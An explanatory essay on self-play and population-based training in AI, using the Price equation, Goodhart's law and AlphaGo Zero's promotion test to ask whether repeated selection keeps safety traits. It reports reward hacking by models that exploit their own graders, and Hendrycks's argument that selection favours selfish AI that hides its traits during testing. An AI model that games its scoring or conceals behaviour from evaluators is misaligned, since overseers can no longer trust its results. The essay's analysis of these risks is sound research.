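# Self-play and population-based training: how they improve AI systems, and whether repeated competition preserves alignment

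## How the two methods work and why their safety is in question

Self-play and population-based training are two ways of improving a machine-learning system through repeated competition. In self-play, a system learns from games against itself or its past versions, or from problems it sets itself. Population-based training (PBT) runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the weak ones with altered copies of the strong ones. DeepMind's board-game programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned by self-play, and researchers now apply it to language models, which write exercises for themselves and train on the answers. Neither method needs much instruction from people once it is running. Both rank results by a score and keep whatever raises it. The safety question is whether a system will keep the limits and values that its designers want but the score leaves out.

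### One turn of each loop

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action a system can take, depending on what the system observes. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. A reward is a number the system receives after an action or at the end of a task, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal of learning as maximising the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A training update changes the weights slightly to make actions more likely if they led to more reward. For example, if a network opens a game of noughts and crosses in the centre with probability 0.30 and those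 games go well, the next update might raise the probability to 0.32. A consideration that never changes a reward has no direct effect on these updates.

Suppose that version 7 of a checkers program plays 1,000 games against itself, choosing the moves for both sides. Training then adjusts its weights to make the winner's moves in each decided game more likely, which produces a candidate for version 8. Some designs adopt the candidate without testing it. Others make it play a match against version 7, say 100 games, and adopt it only if it wins at least 55. This required win rate is called the promotion threshold. Version 8 then starts to play itself. Each round that replaces one version with the next is called a generation. Because the opponent improves along with the learner, nobody has to find an opponent of the right level.

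In population-based training, a group of, say, ten learners practise the same task, each with its own weights and settings. One setting is the learning rate, which determines the size of each update step. After an hour, a supervising program gives each learner a fitness score based on how well it does the task. If learner 3 scores 72 and learner 8 scores 40, the program replaces learner 8's weights and learning rate with learner 3's, multiplies the copied learning rate by 0.8 or 1.2, and lets all ten continue training. The learners don't need to play each other. This matters for safety because the program copies the whole network, including anything else learner 3 picked up in that hour, good or bad.

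The word "population" can be confusing because it has a second meaning in self-play. Zhang and colleagues use "policy population" for the pool of current and past policies from which a learner draws its opponents. A self-play system can keep such a pool without ever replacing one member with a copy of another.

### Samuel's checkers and Tesauro's backgammon

Self-play is nearly as old as machine learning. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel described a program for the IBM 704 computer that looked several moves ahead and rated the positions it could reach. It rated them with what is now called an evaluation function, which gives each board position a number for how good it is (Plaat, 2020, *Learning to Play*). Samuel's function was a weighted sum of board features. For self-play, he split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted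 its function after each move, while Beta kept the same one for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's function. If Beta won, Alpha received a black mark, and after three marks the program set the leading coefficient in Alpha's function to zero to get it unstuck.

Samuel saw that a chance win could give Beta a worse formula, so for a second series of tests he set an early form of promotion threshold, requiring a majority of wins before Beta would adopt anything. Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6 of the first 28 games in that series, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses earlier, though Samuel warned that the figures were not strictly comparable because a programming error had disabled the adoption step for part of the time. The program learned to play better than its author in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. After 28 games, however, the self-taught version still could not win an ending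 with two kings against one in a double corner. The program's later fame also rests partly on weak evidence of its strength, a celebrated 1962 game against R. W. Nealey. IBM billed Nealey as a former Connecticut champion, but he first took that title in 1966, according to *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*.

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, made self-play look much more promising. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, let one neural network choose the moves for both sides, beginning from random weights. The network estimated the outcome of each position, and after every move its weights changed by

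α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ, summed over k = 1 to t.

Here Yₜ is the estimate at move t, α sets the step size, ∇Yₖ measures how each weight affects the estimate at move k, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches. If the network rates White's chances at 0.50 and at 0.60 one move later, the update pulls the earlier estimate upward. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. Until then, the update corrects each estimate using the network's later estimates, with no facts from outside the network.

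TD-Gammon worked surprisingly well. A network given only the raw board position reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games, about equal to Neurogammon, an earlier program by Tesauro that was trained on expert games. With Neurogammon's hand-designed features added, TD-Gammon 1.0 lost about a quarter of a point per game over 51 games against leading players, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session with the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. Human experts changed their standard reply to some opening rolls after seeing TD-Gammon's analysis.

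Tesauro gave part of the credit to the dice, which expose the learner to a variety of positions. He warned that in a game without chance, a system that plays itself could end up in a narrow range of positions with "some horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results." Researchers had already seen such problems in checkers and Go.

### Where a loop measures success

A training loop can measure success in up to three places. A training signal, such as a reward, drives the updates to the weights. A promotion test determines whether a new version replaces the current one. In a population, a fitness score determines which learners to copy. TD-Gammon had only a training signal, while Samuel's program also had a promotion test. PBT uses a fitness score as well as a reward, and the two can differ. For example, a learner may earn reward for every piece it captures but be copied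 based only on the games it wins.

These measurements do not act in the same way. A reward can shape behaviour action by action. A promotion test or a fitness score accepts or rejects an entire network, with all its habits. Designers who care about some limit can put it in at any of the three points, as a penalty in the reward, a safety test beside the promotion match, or a fitness rule that disqualifies offenders. If they put it in at none, nothing in the loop holds the limit in place. (Language models that set their own problems often work with a further filter, a data gate, which decides which of those problems may serve for training. It judges problems, where a promotion threshold judges models.)

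Researchers usually report playing strength as an Elo rating, a scale on which the difference in points between two players predicts their win rates. Ignoring draws, a player rated d points above its opponent should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games. A lead of 100 points predicts a 64% win rate, and a lead of 200 predicts 76%. A promotion threshold of 55% corresponds to a gain of about 35 points. A rating summarizes results against a particular pool of opponents and doesn't show how the wins came about. Elo ratings also place all players on a single line from weak to strong. In a cyclic game, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three can have the same rating even though each always loses to one of the others. Zhang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as the standard example.

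### What the score leaves out

Each of these measurements is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers want. Samuel fixed one term of his formula by hand, the advantage in pieces. He noted that with its sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers and, with learning, could only get better at it, so by its own measure it would improve in every generation. His method tried to make the score of the present position agree with the score a few moves later. He saw that a formula that merely counted the squares on the board would agree perfectly but contain no knowledge of checkers. The fixed piece term prevented this.

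The mathematician Norbert Wiener extended the example of the checkers machines to war in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that nobody could train a machine for push-button war on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for victory in the game did not match what the country actually wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice national survival. In research on self-improving AI, improvement still depends on how success is measured. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement as taking part in producing a better version of oneself or one's outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". The survey traces every failure mode in its chapter on self-evaluation to the clause about the evaluator.

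Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its designers intend, including limits that the score does not measure. The gap between score and intention hardly matters in checkers, where winning is nearly all anyone wants from the program, but it matters a great deal for a system that writes software or handles money. OpenAI described AlphaGo Zero's method as reinforcing an existing training signal, and the quality of that signal limits what such a loop can achieve.

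AlphaGo Zero repeatedly improves its policy by searching through possible moves and then training a network to imitate the result. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, argued that the same repetition would produce systems both powerful and aligned if someone found a procedure that improved a policy and preserved its alignment. He thought that search in pursuit of a simple real-world goal would not preserve alignment, but that letting a nearly aligned policy think for longer might. A reader objected below the post that training a network to imitate the improved policy is not safe by default either. The objection seems right, and it means that both the improvement step and the imitation step have to preserve good behaviour in every generation.

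The training loop produces each generation by pushing the score upward. The safety question is what happens over many generations to a property the score doesn't measure, such as respect for a limit. The property could persist, drift in no particular direction, or decline because candidates with less of it score higher.

Suppose ten learners repair software and are scored on repairs per hour, and five of them have the habit of asking a person before they delete a file. If asking takes time and lowers their scores, the copying step overwrites those five more often than it copies them, and the habit dies out even though nobody chose to remove it. If asking doesn't affect the score, chance alone can still eliminate the habit or spread it to all ten, because the population is so small. If careless deletions often ruin repairs, asking raises the score and the habit spreads. The outcome therefore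 depends on how P and S are related among the candidates that the loop compares, which has to be determined for each task and can't be inferred from the fact that a method uses competition or self-play. A single self-play learner has no rivals to overwrite it, but an update made to improve S can still disturb weights that P depends on.

### Three failures that look alike

A training loop can fail without making a system misaligned. A self-play learner may forget how to counter a strategy that its latest opponent no longer uses, and a language model that trains on its own output may end up giving only a narrow range of answers. In both cases the system loses skill and becomes less useful, but it may still stay within the same limits as before.

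Reward hacking means raising the proxy objective in a way that doesn't advance the goal it stands for. Chen and colleagues report it in loops where a language model grades its own answers and learns to exploit the grader. Because the score rises when this happens, detecting the problem requires measuring the intended result independently. The failure may, however, be limited to the task with the faulty measure.

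A system is misaligned in the wider sense if it pursues goals its designers did not intend, or disregards their limits, in situations that the training loop never scored. Reward hacking might lead to this, but showing that it does requires testing behaviour outside the training task. A Go program that collapses against a bizarre opening has a weakness in its play, which is not evidence about its alignment.

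### What kinds of evidence there are

Mathematical theory can prove that a training loop converges, or that it need not, under stated assumptions, but it doesn't establish whether a real system meets those assumptions. Board-game experiments measure skill cleanly and let researchers see what happens when they remove a promotion threshold. They reveal little about alignment, because the score in a board game almost matches what the researchers intend. Experiments on populations and language models reveal more, because researchers can remove a check or plant a trait that the score ignores, then follow what happens over the generations. A well-controlled experiment of this kind can identify a cause, though usually in small systems and on tasks the researchers chose.

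In an adversarial test, an attacker trains specifically to beat a finished system. An attack that works reliably proves that the system has a weakness, but an attacker that fails may have missed one. Repeated safety tests fit the question best because they measure P itself after each round of improvement. However, they cover only the properties someone thought to test, and without a comparison group they cannot separate the effect of the loop from the effect of any further training.

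Developers' own reports are the main source on the largest systems. Chen and colleagues caution that outsiders can observe practice inside the leading laboratories only through what those laboratories publish, which leaves the most advanced work the least visible. The public literature also contains little on safety. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and placed 60 under foundations, limits and safety combined.

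## Theory: what repeated competition can and cannot guarantee

The firmest guarantees for self-play concern two-player zero-sum games, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. A strategy can be a fixed plan or a random choice among plans with set probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If both sides have the same options, an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average against every opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the only such strategy is to play each move with probability one third.

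### Winning every match and getting nowhere

Suppose version 1 of a rock-paper-scissors program always plays rock. Each new version is trained to be a best response to the previous one, meaning the strategy that does best against it. Version 2 therefore always plays paper, wins every game of its promotion match against version 1, and replaces it. Version 3 plays scissors and wins every game against version 2, and version 4 plays rock and wins every game against version 3. After three promotions, each with a 100% win rate, the program is identical to version 1. No promotion threshold, however high, could have prevented this, because each match compares a candidate only with its immediate predecessor. A match between versions 3 and 1 would have exposed the problem, since version 3 would lose every game.

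In 1951 George Brown proposed a remedy called fictitious play, in which each new strategy is a best response to the average of all earlier play. That year Julia Robinson proved that these averages approach equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Suppose play in rock-paper-scissors starts with rock, and ties between best responses go to the move that was not just played. The sequence is then one rock, two papers and three scissors, followed by a repeating cycle of three rocks, three papers and three scissors. The totals for the three moves never differ by more than two, so after 300 rounds each move's share is within a percentage point of a third.

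Robinson's guarantee applies to the average over the whole history. The newest version in this example still plays a single predictable move, and anyone who knows which move can beat it every time. A developer who keeps only the latest version therefore loses this guarantee.

### Training against a mixture of past policies

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) adapted this idea to neural networks. Its algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a growing set of policies for each player. It plays the policies against each other, records the average results in a table, and uses the table to calculate how often each existing policy should appear as an opponent. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy against that mixture and adds the new policy to the set.

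Several older methods differ from PSRO only in how they choose the mixture. Putting all the weight on the latest finished policy produces the cycle described above. Putting equal weight on every past policy gives fictitious play. The double oracle method uses the equilibrium of the small game formed by the policies found so far. Starting from rock, it adds paper. Paper is the equilibrium between those two, so the method adds scissors. With all three moves in the set, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No response can beat that, so the search ends.

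The double oracle method always reaches an equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games, but in the worst case it must first list every strategy, as it did here, which is infeasible in a game like Go. Lanctot and colleagues also had to replace exact best responses with approximate ones, because reinforcement learning rarely finds the true optimum. They worried that a policy trained only against equilibrium play would be unprepared for situations such play never reaches, so they gave every old policy a minimum chance of being the opponent. Researchers are still developing the method. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), for example, language models generate the policies.

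### Separating real progress from cycles

Most games fall somewhere between a strict ranking of players by skill and a pure cycle like rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that any symmetric zero-sum game between trained agents is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. The function φ(v, w) gives agent v's advantage over agent w, for instance its win rate minus one half. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating f, and v's advantage over w is f(v) − f(w). In the cyclic part, each agent's advantage averages zero over all opponents.

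The cyclic part can cause a promotion match to promote a weaker agent. Suppose A beats B in 80% of games, B beats C in 80%, and C beats A in 65%. The advantages are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.15. Averaging each agent's results over the group, itself included, gives ratings of 0.05 for A, 0 for B and −0.05 for C, so the game has a real ranking with A at the top. But if A is the current version and C is the candidate, C wins 65% of the games and passes a 55% threshold, although it is the weakest of the three. B can then replace C, and A can replace B.

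Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play assumes an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. Where that holds, self-play has an advantage over training against one fixed opponent. Once an agent wins nearly every game against a weak opponent, small changes to its policy hardly affect the results, and it stops learning. Against an opponent of equal strength, those changes still affect the results, so the agent can keep learning.

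They tested the alternative in two games with strong cycles. In one, Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides 10 coins among three areas and wins an area by placing more coins on it than the opponent. Populations trained with PSRO did better than the final agent from self-play. When the comparison included every agent self-play had produced, self-play still came last in the other game, but it slightly outperformed two of the three population methods in Blotto. Part of the benefit therefore came from keeping old agents.

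No finite set of matches can rule out a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues note that an agent that seems worse than another in every respect may belong to a cycle with agents nobody has found yet. A developer who tests a new version against all its predecessors has checked only for cycles among those versions.

### Spinning tops and the size of the population

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) bears on how many opponents are enough. It proposes that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the variety of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the top because few strategies survive among the best players, wide in the middle, and narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything.

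The middle can be very wide. "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Each strategy in the proof uses its early stones to encode an identity number, reads the opponent's number from their stones, and then wins or loses on purpose according to a prearranged table. The table can specify any pattern of wins and losses, including an enormous cycle. People would never play like this, but the result shows that a training method can't hope to escape cycles by going through them one strategy at a time.

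The claim about population size assumes an idealised game made of layers, in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one and all cycles stay within a layer. If a layer has five strategies and the population contains all five, a newcomer that beats every member must come from a higher layer, because a newcomer from the same layer would be one of the five and would have to beat itself. If the population contains only two of the five, a third strategy from the same layer might beat both without bringing any progress. To guarantee progress, the population must therefore be at least as large as the layer it has to cover. If it starts below the widest layer, it must be at least as large as the widest layer.

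This also explains why it helps to imitate human experts first. A program that does so begins near the narrow end, where it needs fewer opponents. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar started this way and then trained in a league, a population that included players trained to expose weaknesses.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested the idea on nine real games with about 1,000 sampled strategies in each. Small populations cycled, while those above a critical size reached the strongest strategy in almost all the experiments. No population size helped in an artificial game with no real ranking, and a single player was enough in one with a perfect ranking. The experiments support the spinning-top picture but don't prove it for the full games, which have far too many strategies to list. We also have no practical way to find out in advance how wide a game's widest layer is.

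Every result so far is about winning the game that the training loop scores. Balduzzi and colleagues deliberately measure a population's diversity by outcomes, ignoring differences in behaviour that don't change who wins. Respect for a safety limit can be one of these differences, so a self-play system might reach a perfect equilibrium whether or not it respects the limit.

### The Price equation: following a trait that the score omits

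Evolutionary biologists have a tool for traits of this kind. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, gives the change in the average value of any trait from one generation to the next:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean(w) + E(w × Δz) / mean(w).

Here z is the trait, such as a model's result on a safety test, and w is the number of copies the model leaves. Δz is the change from the model's own result to the average result of its copies after training. E is the average over all models in the old generation. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive if models with high z tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer.

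*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) explains that the covariance term is the effect of selection. The other term covers changes within a lineage, which in a training loop come from training. This term weights each lineage by the number of copies it leaves, so a change in a model that leaves no copies adds nothing to it.

Four models with safety scores of 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0 have a mean score of 0.85. If they leave 2, 1, 1 and 0 copies respectively, the scores after copying are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.775. Since the mean number of copies is 1, the selection term equals the covariance between number of copies and safety score, 0.775 − 0.85 = −0.075. The average fell because the least safe model left two copies and the safest left none, although no individual model became less safe.

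The result depends on how copying relates to safety. With scores of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 and the same numbers of copies, the covariance is zero and the mean stays at 0.85. If the scores are 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so that the safest model leaves two copies, the covariance is +0.075 and the mean rises to 0.925. The equation uses the actual number of copies each model leaves, so in a small population luck alone can make the covariance positive or negative.

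Training can offset the loss from selection or add to it. If safety training in the original example raises every copy's score by 0.05, the mean falls by only 0.025, and a gain of 0.075 would cancel the loss. If training instead lowers the scores of the winner's two copies by 0.1 each, the mean falls by 0.05 more than it would from selection alone. In a single self-play lineage that adopts every new version, the covariance is zero, so any loss of safety has to come from training.

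A loss of 0.075 in one generation doesn't imply the same loss in every later one. Copying alone can't take the mean below 0.7, the lowest score in the original group, and once all four models are alike the covariance is zero. The decline can continue for many generations only if training or random alteration keeps producing new, less safe variants.

The Price equation is an identity that follows from counting the copies and holds for any numbers, so it cannot be used to predict the covariance. Applying it also requires knowing which parent each new model came from. That is easy in population-based training, where each learner has one parent, but *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2023) cautions that applying the equation outside evolutionary biology is not always straightforward. For example, a model trained on the outputs of several others has no single parent.

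### Goodhart's law: when harder selection stops helping

Goodhart's law is the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A designer who accepts an imperfect score because it is positively related to what they want could run into this problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, asked when the law holds. They wrote the score as M = G + X, where G is the true value and X is the error, and studied what happens to G as a selector keeps a smaller and smaller fraction of candidates, chosen for the highest M.

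The answer depends heavily on how often very large errors occur. Extreme values become rare very quickly in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal bell curve, but remain plausible in a heavy-tailed one, such as a power law. If two candidates have true values of 80 and 20 and the pass mark is 100, the better one needs an error of at least 20 to pass and the worse one an error of at least 80. When errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, an error of 80 almost never happens, so a candidate who passes is almost certainly the better one.

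If the chance of an error above x instead falls in proportion to x to the power −2.5, the better candidate is 32 times as likely to pass, and selection still works well. But if the pass mark rises to 1,000, the candidates need errors of 920 and 980. The better one is then only about 1.17 times as likely to pass, so selection depends almost entirely on error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that when true value is bounded and errors follow a power law, selecting more strictly first raises the expected true value of the top scorers, then lowers it back to the average of candidates picked at random, but not below it. As a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors, they suggest that a score with a correlation of 0.9 with true value shouldn't be used to pick fewer than the top 49% of candidates. By the same guide, picking the top 1% safely would need a correlation of 0.99995.

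The true value can also keep rising. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the errors are independent of the true value and sufficiently light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then raising the pass mark raises the expected true value without bound. If the errors are instead heavy-tailed and the true value's own tail is much lighter, the gain disappears in the limit. They examined two reward models, which are networks trained to score a language model's answers, and found rewards mostly consistent with light tails. That is mildly reassuring, although they doubt that errors and true value are independent in practice. (Other researchers have measured true quality falling as training pushes a learned reward higher.)

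Independence is the weak point when the omitted value is safety. A model may score well *because* it skips a check, so its error is large for the same reason that its true value is low. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption. For normally distributed quantities, with averages set to zero, they found that the expected true value among candidates above a high mark m is approximately

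m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, each extra point on the pass mark brings about 0.8 points of true value. The paper assumes that a is larger than b, which keeps the result positive. Without that assumption it can turn negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point costs 0.25 points of true value. The quantity a + c is the covariance between score and true value, so in this setting its sign determines whether selection helps or harms, as in the Price equation.

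Beyond the normal case, a link between error and true value can be much more damaging. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example in which large errors tend to come with low true values, and stronger selection drives the true value to its minimum. In an earlier example by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the true value falls without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of true value. These constructed examples show only what is possible, but they mean that a good correlation across ordinary candidates doesn't guarantee anything about the few that win after many rounds of selection.

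### Does natural selection favour selfish AI?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies evolutionary reasoning to the whole AI industry. It starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet all three, since developers build many different systems, base new models on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

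Hendrycks then argues that selection will tend to favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread at the expense of others, intentionally or not. Companies and armed forces under competitive pressure will hand more decisions to whichever systems perform best. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law", and will generally outperform it. Even if some developers build well-behaved agents, others can build less scrupulous ones that displace them.

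Developers choose which AI models to copy, much as farmers breed cattle, and they can refuse to copy a dangerous one. Hendrycks argues that in practice this differs little from natural selection, because developers under competition select whatever keeps them competitive. He adds that an agent aware of its situation may hide selfish traits during testing, and that society may come to depend on some agents too heavily to withdraw them.

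The Price equation supports Hendrycks on one point. Because w counts copies regardless of who makes them or why, calling the process breeding doesn't make the covariance positive. But Lewontin's conditions establish only that selection can change a trait, not that less safe systems leave more copies. In the law-breaking example, whether they do depends on how often agents get caught and how much their owners lose as a result. In Hendrycks's own example of evolution outside biology, the web browser, safety helped a product spread. Internet Explorer lost users partly because of its reputation for being vulnerable to security threats.

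Developers can change the covariance by selecting for safety. If the developer in the four-model example refuses to copy any model with a safety score below 0.8, and the models now leave 0, 2, 1 and 1 copies, the mean safety score rises from 0.85 to 0.90. This works only to the extent that the test measures real safety, and the developer has to give up the best-performing model.

A second developer who copies models based on performance alone still ends up at 0.775. If this careless developer's models win three quarters of the market, the average across all models in use is about 0.81, below the original 0.85 despite the careful developer's success. The average falls below 0.85 whenever the careless developer's share exceeds 40%. The breeding reply therefore holds for a single laboratory with a good test, but it holds for the industry only if customers, regulators or courts also keep careless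 developers from growing too fast.

Hendrycks argues that anyone who dismisses natural selection must show either that it won't occur or that it will be weak, with slow adaptation, few agents and little competition. But under the equation, selection could also be strong and still favour safety, if people copy the systems they trust with their money and data.

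## Board-game experiments: self-play with and without a promotion threshold

In theory, a weaker player can win a promotion match, and an unbroken run of wins can hide a cycle in which a later player loses to an earlier one. Two DeepMind programs give some idea of how much this matters in practice. AlphaGo Zero required each new network to win a match before it could replace the current one, while its successor AlphaZero had no such requirement. Both became much stronger than any human Go player.

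### The AlphaGo Zero loop

The first AlphaGo programs learned partly from human games, and one of them beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A year later, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) described a version that started from random weights and learned only from games against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and its recent history and produces a probability p for every move and a value v, which estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win).

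Before each move, the program runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game. The search consists of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position that is new to the tree, and the network then evaluates that position. At each step along the line, the simulation chooses the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + k × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(a)).

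Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through move a, P(a) is the probability the network gave that move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and k sets how much the search explores. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly and moves that the search has rarely tried.

Suppose k is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has a network probability of 0.6, 79 visits and an average value of 0.10, so its total is 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/80 = 0.175. Move B has a probability of 0.1, but its 19 visits have an average value of 0.30, so its total is 0.30 + 0.1 × 10/20 = 0.35. The next simulation tries B. If B keeps looking better, it might finish with 1,200 of the 1,600 visits, with 320 for A and 80 for a third move. The program turns these counts into new probabilities π, which are 0.75 for B, 0.20 for A and 0.05 for the third move.

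For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks moves at random in proportion to these probabilities, which gives it a variety of positions to learn from. After that it plays the most visited move. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and the program labels every position with a result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

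l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player to move won, the term adds (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search. If the network gave A, B and the third move probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, this term is 1.89. It would fall to 0.69 if the network matched the search's probabilities of 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. The last term, with c set to 0.0001, discourages large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games. The updated network then guides the searches in later games.

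### Why the search gives the network something to learn

The network learns to imitate a stronger player, which is the same network aided by a search of 1,600 simulations. In the example, the network initially rated move B poorly but rated the positions that followed it more favourably. The search uses those later ratings to reassess the move. Averaging over many positions also cancels some of the network's errors. The search also uses the rules of the game, which determine exactly which position follows each move and who has won when a simulation reaches the end of a game.

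After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, when the network played whichever move it gave the highest probability. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. Training transfers part of the advantage from search into the network, which makes the next search stronger.

If the network gives a good move a probability near zero, the search may barely explore it, and the network then learns to keep giving it a low probability. AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search so that any move has some chance of being explored. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020), which introduced the program KataGo, reports that the search could still drop a good move suggested by the noise if the move looked bad at first. KataGo therefore forces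 a minimum number of simulations for each move the search has tried. It then subtracts the forced simulations from the training target unless the move proved good, so that the network doesn't learn to play bad moves that were simulated only to meet the minimum.

In its first three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human expert games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours of training, so selecting networks for their resemblance to human experts would have favoured the weaker one.

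### What the 55% test decides

AlphaGo Zero's training saves a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, every 1,000 steps. The checkpoint plays 400 games against the best network so far, both using search, and replaces it if it wins more than 55%. The new best network then plays the next training games, in batches of 25,000. Silver and colleagues introduced the test to keep the quality of these games high, and set the threshold above 50% to avoid promoting networks that had only been lucky.

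A failed match doesn't undo any training. The match affects only which network plays the training games, and the weights continue to change from where they were. If a developer put a safety test at the same point, a checkpoint that failed it would not generate any data, but the network in training would keep whatever behavior had caused the failure unless later updates happened to remove it.

AlphaZero does not use AlphaGo Zero's 55% rule or any other promotion test. It keeps a single network, updates it continually, and always uses the latest weights to play the training games (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). KataGo later brought back a promotion test but made it much easier, requiring a candidate to win only 100 of 200 games.

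The table shows how often candidates of different true strengths would pass each test, assuming the games are independent and the candidate has the same chance of winning each one. "More than 55%" of 400 games means at least 221 wins.

| Candidate's true win rate | Elo difference | Passes AlphaGo Zero's test | Passes KataGo's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −35 | about 1 time in 40,000 | 9% |
| 50% | 0 | 2% | 53% |
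| 52% | +14 | 11% | 74% |
| 55% | +35 | 48% | 93% |
| 60% | +70 | 98% | over 99% |

If exactly 220 wins were enough, an equally strong candidate would pass AlphaGo Zero's test 2.6% of the time instead of 2.0%. KataGo's test promotes an equally strong candidate slightly more than half the time, because a tie counts as a pass. It also promotes some candidates that are a little weaker, but almost never one that is 100 points weaker, so it mainly protects against a network that has gone badly wrong.

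AlphaGo Zero's stricter test rejects most candidates that are only slightly better. Training continues after a rejection, so small gains add up. If every checkpoint is 5 Elo points stronger than the one before, the seventh is 35 points ahead of the current best network and has about an even chance of passing. The drawback is that a weaker network plays the training games in the meantime.

Passing the test once is also weaker evidence than the 2% figure implies, because many candidates are tested. Training for three days took 700,000 steps, enough for about 700 checkpoints. If 50 candidates were all as strong as the current network, the chance that at least one would pass is about 64%. Matches of this length are also imprecise. Wu played three 400-game matches between KataGo and ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero, and the uncertainty in each was about 36 Elo points in either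 direction, as large as the improvement required under AlphaGo Zero's rule.

Promotion tests take extra computation. If all 700 of AlphaGo Zero's checkpoints played their 400 test games, that would be 280,000 games, nearly 6% of the number it played for training. KataGo trained on up to 28 GPUs, two of which ran promotion matches.

The promotion test protects against bad updates. If a damaged network generates the training games, the next network learns from poor play and the damage can spread. A match against the previous best network will usually reveal a sudden drop in strength before this happens. It won't reveal a cycle, because the candidate doesn't play older versions. It also can't reveal a weakness that both networks share and neither exploits, like the ones that attackers trained against KataGo later found. A candidate might also forget how to answer an opening that the current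 network never plays, and still win 60% of its games.

### Did dropping the test do any harm?

AlphaZero played 100 games of Go against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, and won 60 to 40. This result doesn't by itself show that the promotion test was unnecessary or harmful, because AlphaZero also differed in many other ways. It learned from 21 million games instead of 4.9 million. Each of its 700,000 training steps used 4,096 positions instead of 2,048, and it ran 800 simulations per move in training instead of 1,600. It also lacked one of AlphaGo Zero's advantages, the extra training examples created by rotating and reflecting the board.

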